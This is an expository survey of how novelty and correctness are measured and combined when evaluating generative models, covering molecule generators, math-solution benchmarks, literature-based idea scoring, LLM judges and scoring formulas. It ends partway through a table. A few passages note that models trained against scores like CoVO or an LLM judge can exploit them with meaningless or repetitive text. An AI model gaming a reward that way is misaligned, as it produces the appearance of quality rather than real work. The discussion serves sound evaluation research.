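Chemists use generative models to propose molecules that might become drugs. They commonly score a model by the percentages of its outputs that are chemically valid, different from one another, and absent from the training data. Philipp Renz and colleagues showed in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2020) that a trivial program does well on all three measures. Their program, AddCarbon, takes a molecule from the training data and inserts one carbon atom.

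Adding a carbon atom to ethanol, the alcohol in wine, can give propanol, a real and different substance. If the training data contain ethanol but not propanol, the output counts as entirely new. AddCarbon has learned nothing about chemistry, but it can produce a huge number of such molecules.

AddCarbon's molecules pass the verifier, so a correctness gate doesn't exclude them. The gate works properly, and the fault lies in the novelty test, which checks only for exact copies. A better test would measure how far each molecule is from its nearest neighbour in the training data. The designer would then have to decide which differences matter, since a tiny change to a molecule can sometimes greatly change what it does.

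### Known solutions, and what counts as a different one

Popular competition problems often have several published solutions, which make a convenient reference set. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) describes a test in which a language model receives a problem and the first k solutions that competitors posted online, and must find a different one. A second language model checks whether the new solution is correct, then whether it differs from the references. A larger k makes the task harder because the common approaches are already taken, so novelty scores are comparable only if k was the same.

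*CreativityPrism* (2025) gives the judge prompts for these two checks, and both leave gaps. Under the correctness prompt, the judge checks only whether the solution reaches the same final result as a reference. An invalid argument that happens to end in the right number could pass, and the judge might then mistake its invalid step for a new idea. Under the novelty prompt, the judge can also rate a solution as novel because it is much more complex than the others, so a pointless detour could earn credit.

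The harder problem is deciding when two solutions are really different. Suppose three students solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Anna writes x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2, Ben writes x = 5/2 ± √(25/4 − 6), and Carla writes (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. They all get 2 and 3. Anna and Ben both used the quadratic formula but arranged it differently, while Carla factored the expression, so the three texts contain only two strategies.

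Measures at different levels count these solutions differently. A wording measure compares the words and symbols, so Anna's and Ben's solutions may look far apart. An embedding measure uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and calculates the distance between the lists. For a strategy-level measure, a person or a language model judges whether two solutions take the same approach.

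Lee, Kim and colleagues compared all three in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). They count two approaches as different if there is a meaningful difference in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint (coordinates instead of classical geometry, for example). Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two labels for each pair. The wording and embedding measures sometimes put two solutions with the same approach farther apart than two with different approaches.

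Lee and colleagues found two causes. The first is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of material whatever their approach, because they all restate the conditions and perform similar preliminary steps. The median overlap was 61% of the words, which can obscure differences in approach. The second is that small rewordings, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches.

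In a larger test, five existing measures usually distinguished a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two. They did much worse when both sets contained several approaches and one set had one more than the other. These measures are useful for detecting when all the solutions use the same approach, but not for counting approaches.

A language model, GPT-5.2, did better. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. It matched the labels on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed but, by subtraction, on only six of the other 16, where Lee and colleagues had to settle the label themselves. Some of those 16 may have no right answer. For example, if a fourth student solves the equation by completing the square, that could count as a new strategy or as just the derivation of Anna's formula. A judge like this seems good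 enough for evaluation, but using it to group solutions by strategy when training a model is riskier, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### The published literature

The natural reference set for a research idea is all published research. Older measures look for unusual combinations in a paper's reference list, on the theory that new knowledge recombines old knowledge. These measures are indirect, since scientists also cite papers to criticise them. Newer systems search for similar papers and compare their content with the idea.

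Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, use this method for ideas in AI research. A language model first rewrites each idea in a standard form with four parts: its aim, its main advance, its methods and its experiments. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and uses embeddings to calculate how similar each result is to the idea. It combines these similarities as

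s = 0.6 × (highest similarity) + 0.4 × (average similarity).

The highest similarity gets more weight because one earlier paper with the same idea is enough to make it old. An S-shaped curve turns s into a score between 0 and 5:

similarity-based novelty = 5 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − 0.72)))].

When s is 0.72, the score is 2.5. A language model also estimates the idea's novelty, and the final score is weighted 70% to the similarity-based score and 30% to the model's estimate. Wang and colleagues chose these weights partly for their agreement with human judgements. The combined score had a correlation of 0.724 with those judgements, only slightly higher than the 0.698 for similarity alone. The language model's estimate alone had a correlation of 0.651.

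This can fail when the search misses a similar paper, as an invented example shows. Suppose the search finds ten papers with an average similarity of 0.60, and the closest has a similarity of 0.90. Then s is 0.78, and if the language model's estimate is 4, the idea scores about 2.3. Now suppose the search misses the closest paper, perhaps because it uses different vocabulary. The next closest has a similarity of 0.65, the average falls to 0.57, and the same idea scores about 3.9.

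LigBench separates good papers from weaker ones to some extent. In a sample of 50 submissions to NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, the accepted papers had an average novelty of 2.63 and the rejected ones 2.23. Its scores for ideas that GPT-5.2 wrote on request are harder to believe. Those ideas scored 2.58 for novelty, almost as high as the accepted papers, and 3.97 for overall quality, compared with 2.55 for the accepted papers, even though nobody had yet tried any of them. The scores may therefore be more useful for comparing ideas from similar sources than for comparing a model's proposals with finished research.

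### "Open" problems with published answers

An incomplete reference set caused a mistake in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". He labels a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

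Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 helped locate earlier solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more. This was useful because the solutions are scattered through decades of journals and can be very hard to find. One was in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem. At the end of that month, Bloom's list still showed 685 of 1,105 problems as open.

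A verifier couldn't have prevented this mistake, because a published proof can be correct. Similar cases have followed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, put them into a form that a proof checker could test. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of these problems, number 397, turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team.

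*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives some idea of how often AI solutions to open problems turn out to be already published. In one project, an AI system worked through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Human experts who examined the results classified 13 problems as resolved. Five of the solutions seemed new, and eight were already in the literature. In a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, 57 contributions had little human involvement and no known precedent. For another 24, comparable published work turned up later.

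Careful curators can also miss existing results. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove a problem taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list in group theory, because its answer was already in print. A search that finds no precedent doesn't prove that a result is new, so anyone claiming novelty should report where and when they searched.

This does not mean that AI systems only rediscover old results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques, but it names three exceptions. One is the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

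### The model's own expectations

Surprisal requires no library or access to training data, because the scoring model's own predictions serve as the reference set. The usual way to compare texts of different lengths is by their average surprisal per word.

This measure gives its highest scores to nonsense. If someone draws words at random from a list of 50,000, their average surprisal can't be lower than log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per word, whatever model does the scoring. Ordinary prose is far more predictable to a good language model, so the random words would easily outscore a brilliant essay. Surprisal also rises when a writer says something familiar in an odd way. "The city where the Louvre stands" is a less expected answer than "Paris", but it adds no information about the capital of France. CORE avoids part of this problem by scoring claims instead of wording.

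In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tried to make models write less predictably by using a sampler that favours words unrelated to the recent text, as long as the model assigns them a reasonable probability. The share of four-word sequences absent from the training data roughly doubled, but he couldn't detect any difference in the ideas.

The same preprint, first published in August 2026, contains a good example of a judge whose reference set was too small. Ono Filho gave a model one opening sentence and had it continue for 4,500 tokens without any task. It soon fell into loops, once repeating "Highly recommended" for about two thousand tokens. A penalty on repeated words removed the literal loops, but the text was still dull. He then also inserted the start of a new subject after every 150 tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," and let the model continue. He used four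 of these openings in rotation.

Claude Opus 5 scored short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise and for how well they connected distant parts of the text. It could read the 600 tokens before each passage. Compared with the penalty alone, the interruptions raised surprise by 1.42 points and connection by 2.37.

Much of the second gain was false. The model had picked up the rotation, and it often repeated what it had written the last time an opening appeared. When the interruptions came every 150 or 300 tokens, between 65% and 80% of the passages were mostly copies of earlier ones. At 300 tokens, 62% of the passages had originals too far back for the judge to read, so it scored old text as surprising and, above all, well connected. When Ono Filho counted only fresh passages, the gain in surprise fell slightly, to 1.19, but the gain in connection fell to 0.71.

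He had also found a simpler error in the first version of the study. Some passages included the sentences he had inserted himself, and the judge had given the model credit for those too. A plain text search would have caught both errors, so anyone who uses a judge to score long texts should run that search first.

### What a simple baseline would have missed

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest books or films, define novelty more practically. A bookshop that recommends the current bestseller is often right, but the customer would probably have found the book anyway. In 2010, Mouzhi Ge and colleagues proposed comparing a system's recommendations with those of a simple baseline, such as a list of the most popular items, and counting only those that the baseline missed and the customer finds useful.

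Suppose a shop recommends ten books and the customer likes seven, five of which are bestsellers. If the measure counts only liked books that are not bestsellers, the shop's system scores two. A rival system that recommends ten obscure books, of which the customer likes one, scores only one, even though all ten were unexpected. The measure therefore counts novelty only among correct recommendations.

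For a language model, the baseline could be the answers that an ordinary model gives most often. This takes little compute and measures whether the new system finds anything useful that the ordinary model doesn't, which users care about. But the designer chooses the baseline, and a poor choice makes almost any system look inventive. Even with a good baseline, the measure shows only that the baseline didn't include an answer, not that the answer is new to the world.

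### Can a judge recognise novelty?

Many of these methods rely at some point on a language model's judgement. In an early test, Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2025, *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper*) had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) score papers that expert reviewers had rated at different levels of novelty, and it gave them all the top score. The paper showed only a few examples, and that model is now very old.

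Later models do discriminate. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 72 people who had science or engineering degrees. Both rated students' solutions to practical problems, such as reducing traffic congestion. The reference scores came from at least three trained engineers per solution. Individual human ratings correlated at 0.44 with these scores, or 0.47 if the raters first saw three scored examples. The two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.60 and 0.67 without examples and 0.74 and 0.76 with them.

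Some of this gap may exist because each person used the five-point scale a little differently, while a model applies it more consistently, so the gap doesn't prove that the models understood originality better. Laverghetta and colleagues also asked for separate ratings of how uncommon, how remote from everyday ideas and how clever each solution was. The human raters treated these qualities as related but distinct, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.67. Once the models had seen examples, they rated the qualities almost identically, and some correlations with originality reached 0.99. Such a model may predict the average expert score quite well but be unable to tell a clever solution from one that is merely strange.

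Judges can also respond to an author's claim of novelty instead of the work itself. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) studied 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT rated each article from its title and abstract alone. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases such as "for the first" or "a novel approach". Articles with these phrases scored higher on average in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of the 34 subjects, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour.

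The differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.13 points for originality on a scale from 1 to 4. They may also be partly deserved, because researchers who have done something new have good reason to mention it. Kousha and Thelwall tried to check this against human judgements, but the assessors had destroyed the scores for individual articles, leaving only departmental averages. Their data therefore show an association, but not that the phrases caused the higher scores.

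Experiments provide better evidence of a cause. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which researchers had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty sound either more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers then scored the papers. Assertive wording generally raised the scores and cautious wording generally lowered them, though the effect varied by model. Most such experiments have used machine learning papers, so the effect may differ in other fields.

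A judge can apparently reward the language of novelty and still overlook actual novelty. In another study, human reviewers assessed 139 research proposals for the Austrian Science Fund, and the proposals they considered more novel were more likely to win funding. Novelty gave no such advantage when ChatGPT-4o chose between pairs of the same proposals.

Language models may still be the best automatic option for some kinds of writing. Saakyan and colleagues found that, on a separate set of texts, a language model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences more closely than an n-gram measure did. The models were weakest at spotting expressions that didn't fit their context, so they could easily mistake an awkward phrase for an original one.

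## How can correctness and novelty be combined in one score?

Evaluators who measure correctness and novelty separately usually want to combine the two scores to rank answers or models. The formula can affect the ranking as much as the measurements do. Some common formulas can rank an unusual wrong answer above a correct one, and two evaluators with identical data can rank the same models in opposite orders because they divided by different totals.

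### Four rules and three answers

Suppose a teacher marks three answers for quality and novelty, each from 0 to 1, and counts an answer as correct if its quality is at least 0.5. The routine answer is the textbook solution (quality 1.0, novelty 0.1). The fresh answer uses a new method but contains a small slip (quality 0.9, novelty 0.6). The wild answer is mostly nonsense, so it resembles nothing in the textbook (quality 0.1, novelty 0.95). Most teachers would want the fresh answer to get the highest combined score.

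| Rule | Routine | Fresh | Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.85 on quality | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.228 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 on quality | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 on quality | 0.280 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Product | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.095 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.182 | 0.720 | 0.181 |
| Novelty, with a gate at quality 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.000 |

A weighted sum trades quality against novelty at a fixed rate, so enough novelty can make up for any loss of quality. The fresh answer scores highest when the weight on quality is between about 0.30 and 0.83. Above that range the routine answer scores highest, and below it the wild one does. A weight in that range gives a sensible result, but the designer has to find one, and it stops working if someone changes the scale on which novelty is measured.

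A 10% rise in novelty increases the product of novelty and quality as much as a 10% rise in quality does, and rescaling either measure doesn't change the ranking. The harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum, can never be more than double the lower of the two numbers, so it heavily penalises imbalance. Both rules are symmetrical, so they give the routine answer and the wild one almost the same score. That seems wrong for most purposes, because a student who copies the routine answer at least learns something true.

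Once an answer passes the gate, its quality no longer affects its score. An answer that only just counts as correct, with quality 0.5 and novelty 0.7, would score higher than the fresh one.

### Can a wrong answer outrank a correct one?

This depends on whether the verifier gives a plain pass or fail, or a grade.

| Rule | Pass or fail | Graded quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, if quality has less than half the weight | Yes |
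| Product | No | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | No | Yes |
| Gate | No | No |

If quality can only be 0 or 1, the product and the gate are the same formula. The harmonic mean gives different numbers but the same ranking. All three give every wrong answer zero. A weighted sum gives a wrong answer at most 1 − w, where w is the weight on quality, and a correct answer at least w, so wrong answers can't outscore correct ones once w reaches one half. Levi's limit on boldness, q ≤ 1, is the same condition because it gives probability at least half the weight.

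When quality is graded, only the gate reliably stops a failing answer from outscoring a passing one. An answer with quality 0.4 and novelty 0.9 fails the teacher's standard, but its product is 0.36 and its harmonic mean is 0.55, far above the routine answer's 0.10 and 0.18. This is a good reason to be cautious about replacing a pass-or-fail verifier with a judge's score out of ten.

Under the gate in the table, a correct answer with no novelty scores zero, the same as a wrong one. Giving every correct answer a basic credit fixes this. If a correct answer gets 0.5, plus up to 0.5 more for novelty, the routine answer scores 0.55, the fresh one scores 0.80 and the wild one still scores zero.

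The guarantee also holds only for what the verifier accepts as correct. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are correct and ten of those are new. The verifier accepts all the correct answers and, by mistake, 2% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 18. Most of those 18 probably look new, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. If all of them do, 18 of the 28 answers that get credit for novelty are wrong. A verifier's error rate can therefore be too small to change the correctness score much and still make the score for novelty among correct answers unreliable.

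### Averages

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, scores creativity as the mean of usefulness and novelty, the simplest weighted sum. A language model reduces each proposed solution to its core idea, so that a long plan has no advantage over a short one, and then rates the idea on both qualities. A useless idea that nobody has had before would score 0.5, the same as a perfect solution that everybody knows. A separate score, which isn't included in the mean, measures whether the idea obeys the rules of the problem.

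*CreativityPrism* averages scores for quality, novelty and diversity across eight tasks. Its overall scores for 17 models can hide large differences in these three measures. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, scores 0.462 overall, and the much larger Llama3.3-70B scores 0.446. Their quality is almost equal and Llama scores higher on novelty (0.404 against 0.340), but OLMo is ahead overall because its answers are more diverse. The paper presents the overall score only as an aid to comparison and advises researchers to use whichever of the three measures suits their purpose.

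Another reason to distrust an average novelty score is that it can combine measures that have little in common. In CreativityPrism, models that did well on one measure of quality tended to do well on the others, and the same was true of diversity, but the novelty measures agreed much less. A measure of surprising turns in short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with a measure of new techniques in computer programs. CreativityPrism attributes this to each measure using a different reference set.

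### The harmonic mean

Padmakumar and colleagues calculate their harmonic mean of quality and unseen word sequences for each output, then average over outputs. For the household problems in MacGyver, using six-word sequences, the reference solutions scored 0.86, OLMo-1B 0.36, OLMo-7B 0.52 and OLMo-7B-Instruct 0.66, with most of the difference coming from quality.

The opposite happened for single lines of poetry, where OLMo-7B-Instruct scored 0.59 with five-word sequences and the reference lines scored 0.36. Their quality was practically the same, but the model scored higher because its lines contained about twice the share of unseen sequences. Professional writers reject most phrases of that kind as uncreative, so the model's higher score means less than the MacGyver results do, but a reader couldn't tell that from the combined scores alone.

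A later version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2026), adds newer models and sizes up to 32 billion parameters. It finds that only some of the models not trained to follow instructions write less novel text than people. Larger models score higher because their quality is better. OLMo-2 also scores higher than the original OLMo of the same size, because its text is more original. Changing the prompt has a much smaller effect, and often raises originality but lowers quality.

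### The product

In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score computer programs by multiplying quality by novelty. They used GPT-4.1 to build 1,859 problems of two kinds. For the first kind, the model merged working code from different fields into one program and then wrote a problem that the program solves. For the second, it solved an existing problem repeatedly, each time with one more ban on something in its last solution.

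Quality is whether the program passes its tests. Novelty is the distance between the program and a baseline solution, or the programs that went into the merger:

novelty = (1 − similarity of embeddings) + (1 − share of four-character sequences in common).

The creativity score is the average of quality times novelty over all programs. Because quality is pass or fail, novelty counts only for programs that pass, and no failing program can outrank a passing one. On a sample of programs, the score's rankings correlated at 0.78 with those of human experts.

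*CreativeBench* reports that larger models were more often correct but their programs differed less from the baseline. The product alone can't show this pattern, because a model that solves 30% of the problems with an average novelty of 1.0 gets the same score, 0.30, as one that solves 60% with an average of 0.5. The finding doesn't contradict the OLMo results, in which originality hardly changed with size, because the OLMo study compared text with the training data, while *CreativeBench* compares programs with a known solution.

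### Gates, from evolving robots to mathematics

Gates for novelty are older than language models. In evolutionary computing, a program improves designs by repeatedly copying and altering the best ones. Around 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which selects the designs that behave least like earlier ones and ignores how close they are to the goal. This can get a search out of dead ends, but when there are vast numbers of possibilities, most new behaviour is useless. They therefore proposed minimal criteria, under which a design that fails a basic test, such as a walking robot that falls over, gets no credit for novelty.

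If none of the starting designs pass a strict gate, they all score zero and the search has nothing to guide it. The same applies to a language model given problems it never solves.

Quality-diversity search sorts designs into groups by behaviour and keeps the best in each group, so a reliable crawler doesn't have to compete with a fast runner. For mathematics, this would mean keeping the clearest correct proof for each strategy. Unlike the gate, this method would take account of differences in quality among correct proofs, but it requires a trustworthy way to sort proofs by strategy.

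*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows that scoring novelty alone can favour random answers. The Divergent Association Task, a psychological test, asks people for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and scores the average distance in meaning between them. No family of language models beat a program that drew random nouns from a dictionary. A new version of the test also requires the words to relate to a cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Novelty counts only if the words' relatedness to the cue exceeds a minimum set using randomly chosen words.

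Under this gate, smaller model families often did best, while advanced ones stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training makes models more appropriate but less creative. The scoring rule may also contribute, because relatedness beyond the minimum earns no points. A model that follows the instruction to stay relevant more closely than the gate requires will lose points.

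Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, apply a gate to programming. GPT-4 solved each of 199 easy competition problems, a random technique from its solution (such as a for-loop) went onto a list of banned techniques, and GPT-4 tried again, up to five times. The resulting lists became the test for other models. Their score, NeoGauge, averages the following product over all programs:

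One way to combine correctness and novelty is to multiply a score for each. For a program, the correctness score is 1 if the program is correct and uses no banned technique, and 0 otherwise. The novelty score is the share of the program's techniques that appear in none of 30 human solutions. An incorrect program therefore scores 0 however novel it is, and so does a correct program that uses only techniques found in the human solutions.

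Lu and colleagues had a small model, CodeGemma-7B, search through many possible programs before choosing one. The average share of new techniques rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, however many techniques were banned. But NeoGauge, which counts novelty only in correct programs, rose by less than one point, and not at all with three or more bans. Hardly any of the extra novelty was in programs that worked.

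CreativeMath, the test in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, uses three language models to judge each solution. All three must judge it correct, but two are enough to judge it novel, since novelty is more a matter of opinion. Requiring agreement on correctness is sensible because passing even a few wrong solutions can do a lot of damage. It doesn't catch mistakes that all three judges share, though, and they check only whether the solution reaches the reference result.

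### Scores from probabilities alone

Some scores do without a verifier and take both qualities from a language model's own probabilities. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more likely a reply x becomes once the request z is known:

log p(x | z) − log p(x).

"I don't know" is a fairly likely reply to almost anything, so knowing the question makes it only slightly more likely, and its mutual information score is low. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues applied mutual information to chatbots in 2016 to make replies both more diverse and more appropriate. DialoGPT's re-ranking step uses the same idea.

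Franceschelli and Musolesi adapt the formula into a score called CoVO:

CoVO = λᵥ log p(z | x) − λₒ log p(x | z).

The first term stands for value. It is high if someone could guess the request from the output, as they could guess "write a sonnet" from a good sonnet. The second term is the output's surprisal, and the two λs are weights.

With equal weights and exact probabilities, this score does not depend on relevance. By Bayes' theorem, the difference between the two logarithms equals log p(z) − log p(x), and since the request z is fixed, only the overall rarity of the output x matters. For example, suppose a request has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and a relevant reply has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ after the request and 10⁻²⁵ in general. The request can be inferred from the reply with certainty, so in base-10 logarithms the reply scores 0 + 20 = 20. A string of nonsense with a probability of 10⁻³⁰,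 whatever came before it, scores −5 + 30 = 25.

Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge this reading of the equal-weight formula. In practice, they average over tokens, compare each token with the most likely alternative, and add a question such as "How would you describe this text?" before estimating p(z | x), so the terms don't cancel exactly. They still warn that a model can exploit the score by writing meaningless text or repeating the request, and they saw a few such failures when they trained on CoVO alone.

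The results suggest that CoVO needs something else to protect quality. When Llama-3-8B was trained on CoVO alone, its poems followed the requested line structure much less often, scoring 0.08 instead of 0.36. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model kept the score at 0.30. On NoveltyBench, which counts distinct answers among ten, another small Llama model's count rose from 4.3 to 8.7 with no loss of judged quality.

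In mathematics, training with both CoVO and a reward for correct final answers barely changed accuracy on a standard test, from 33.6% to 33.8%. The solutions used slightly more varied wording, but an embedding measure of their meaning didn't change. CoVO is therefore promising as an addition to a verifier, but it can't replace one.

### Novel among correct, or novel and correct?

Even if the correctness check makes no mistakes, novelty can be reported as a share of correct solutions or as a share of all attempts. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems. The first solves 10, five of them in a new way, and the second solves 80, 20 of them in a new way. Solutions that are both novel and correct make up 50% of the first model's correct solutions and 25% of the second's, but 5% of the first model's attempts and 20% of the second's.

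The share of all attempts that are both novel and correct is the better measure for anyone who wants new solutions from a given number of attempts. The share of correct answers that are novel is also a valid measure, for describing what a model's answers are like when it succeeds. It can be very uncertain, because five novel answers out of ten correct ones is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

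This changes the order of real models. CreativeMath reports both figures, and GPT-4o and Yi-1.5-34B swap places.

| Model | Correct | Novel and correct | Novel among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 58.8% | 48.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 43.0% | 29.1% | 67.7% |

The paper also concludes that difficult problems encourage creativity. Averaged over ten models, the share of correct solutions that were novel rose from 55% on AMC 8, a contest for middle-school pupils, to 83% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. But correctness fell from 72% to 35%. Multiplying the two averages roughly estimates the share of all solutions that were both correct and novel, which fell from about 40% to 29%.

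The rise in novelty with difficulty may come from the verifier. Novelty among correct solutions stayed between 54% and 63% through five contests, then jumped to between 77% and 83% in the three olympiads. Olympiad problems mostly ask for proofs, and the question often includes the statement to be proved, so checking that a solution "reaches the same result" is a very weak test. Correctness also stopped falling at that point. These 2024 models supposedly solved 36% of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the same as on the much easier AIME. Although each model was given one full solution before it answered, some of the "novel" proofs were probably wrong.

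Another of the paper's figures is high largely because of how the test works. About 95% of the novel solutions differed from every known human solution, which the paper presents as a sign of great creative potential. But in 400 of the 605 cases, the model had already received all the known solutions, so any solution that differed from those it received automatically differed from every known one.

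Scoring novelty only among correct answers can also make equally inventive models look different. Suppose that, for every model, one correct solution in ten is new on 60 routine problems and half are new on 20 open-ended ones. A model that solves only the open-ended problems has a novelty rate of 50%, while one that solves all 80 has a rate of 20%, though it is just as inventive on each problem. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses only correct answers to mathematics and trivia questions, because nonsense is trivially new. Comparisons between large and small models on such data are safest when they use only the questions that both answered correctly.

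### Separate averages

Some evaluations report average correctness and average novelty side by side. If 60% of a model's answers are correct and 50% are novel, the share that is both could be anything from 10% to 50%. In general, if the shares are C and N, the share that is both lies between max(0, C + N − 1) and min(C, N).

GPT-4's results on the programming test show how much the separate figures leave out. The last column below is NeoGauge divided by the share of programs that passed the gate.

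| Banned techniques | Passed the gate | New techniques, all programs | NeoGauge | New techniques, passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% | – |
| 5 | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.0% | – |

With five bans, GPT-4's programs looked their most inventive, but none passed the gate. Although 2.1% passed their tests and 14.4% avoided the banned techniques, no program did both.

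The last column shows that, surprisingly, passing programs contained a larger share of new techniques than programs in general, so novelty here was not just a by-product of error. But only about seven programs passed with two bans and about three with three bans, so this could be chance. This share also measures novelty among correct answers, and it kept rising while the number of novel working programs fell.

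### When to report a frontier

A frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. For language models, it is usually plotted with quality on one axis and novelty on the other.

Reporting correctness and novelty separately is better when users disagree about how much correctness they would give up for novelty. A novelist looking for ideas may accept nine bad suggestions for one good one, while an engineer may not accept any bad ones. Separate scores are also better when a setting such as temperature can raise originality while lowering quality, as it did with OLMo, because a single score at one temperature could make that trade-off look like a real improvement.

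A weighted sum can also leave out options that a frontier would include. If the teacher had a fourth answer, with quality 0.93 and novelty 0.35, none of the other three would beat it on both measures. But no weight would rank it first, because either the routine answer or the fresh one would always score higher.

A frontier of correctness and novelty can include wrong answers. The wild answer is on it because no other answer is as novel, and so is a program that draws random words. The correctness gate therefore has to come first, and the graph should show only the answers that pass it.

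A single score is enough when one model is better on both correctness and novelty, because any reasonable way of combining the two will rank that model higher. A program also needs a single score to choose one answer or to reward a model during training. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the most useful report often gives the numbers of attempts, correct answers and new correct answers, so readers can calculate whichever percentage they need.

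## Do chat models give the same few answers, and do ratings cause it?

Many requests have many acceptable answers. If someone asks a chatbot for a capital city in Africa, about fifty answers are correct, and correctness-only scoring gives them all the same mark. Chat models still tend to give the same few answers. Researchers disagree about how severe this repetition is and whether people's ratings of models' answers cause it.

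### Counting different answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 requests of this kind for *NoveltyBench*. They wrote 100 and took the other 1,000 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five sample replies. Eight people gave seven different names. When asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota five times, while the eight people chose eight different cars.

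The five Toyota replies are all worded differently, so a count of different texts would miss the repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore group answers by function, counting two as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. For example, a story with the same plot but new character names doesn't count as a new answer.

To automate this, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. The model compares each new answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none match. distinct_k is the number of classes among k answers. The paper gives the model's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another, so small differences in distinct_k probably mean little.

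A second measure, utility_k, also takes account of quality and of the user's patience. It assumes that after each answer the user has a probability p of asking for another, which the benchmark sets at 0.8. Later answers therefore count for less, and an answer from a class that the user has already seen earns nothing:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

Here new_i is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, and u_i is that answer's quality from 1 to 10. A reward model, trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, assigns this quality. The fraction in front caps the score at 10.

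Suppose someone asks a model five times for a kitten's name.

| Answer | Quality | New class? | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 8 | Yes | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| Luna, with a different explanation | 8 | No | 0.800 | 0.00 |
| Milo | 6 | Yes | 0.640 | 3.84 |
| Luna | 8 | No | 0.512 | 0.00 |
| Pepper | 7 | Yes | 0.410 | 2.87 |

There are three classes, so distinct_5 is 3. The credits add up to 14.71, and multiplying that by the fraction, 0.297, gives a utility_5 of 4.4. Five different names with the same quality scores would have scored 7.5, and answering Luna five times would have scored 2.4. Quality is never below 1, so a bad but unusual answer still gets a little credit, which a correctness gate would not give it.

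The benchmark tested 20 models, with ten answers to each request. These are some of the results, from the most varied model to the least.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
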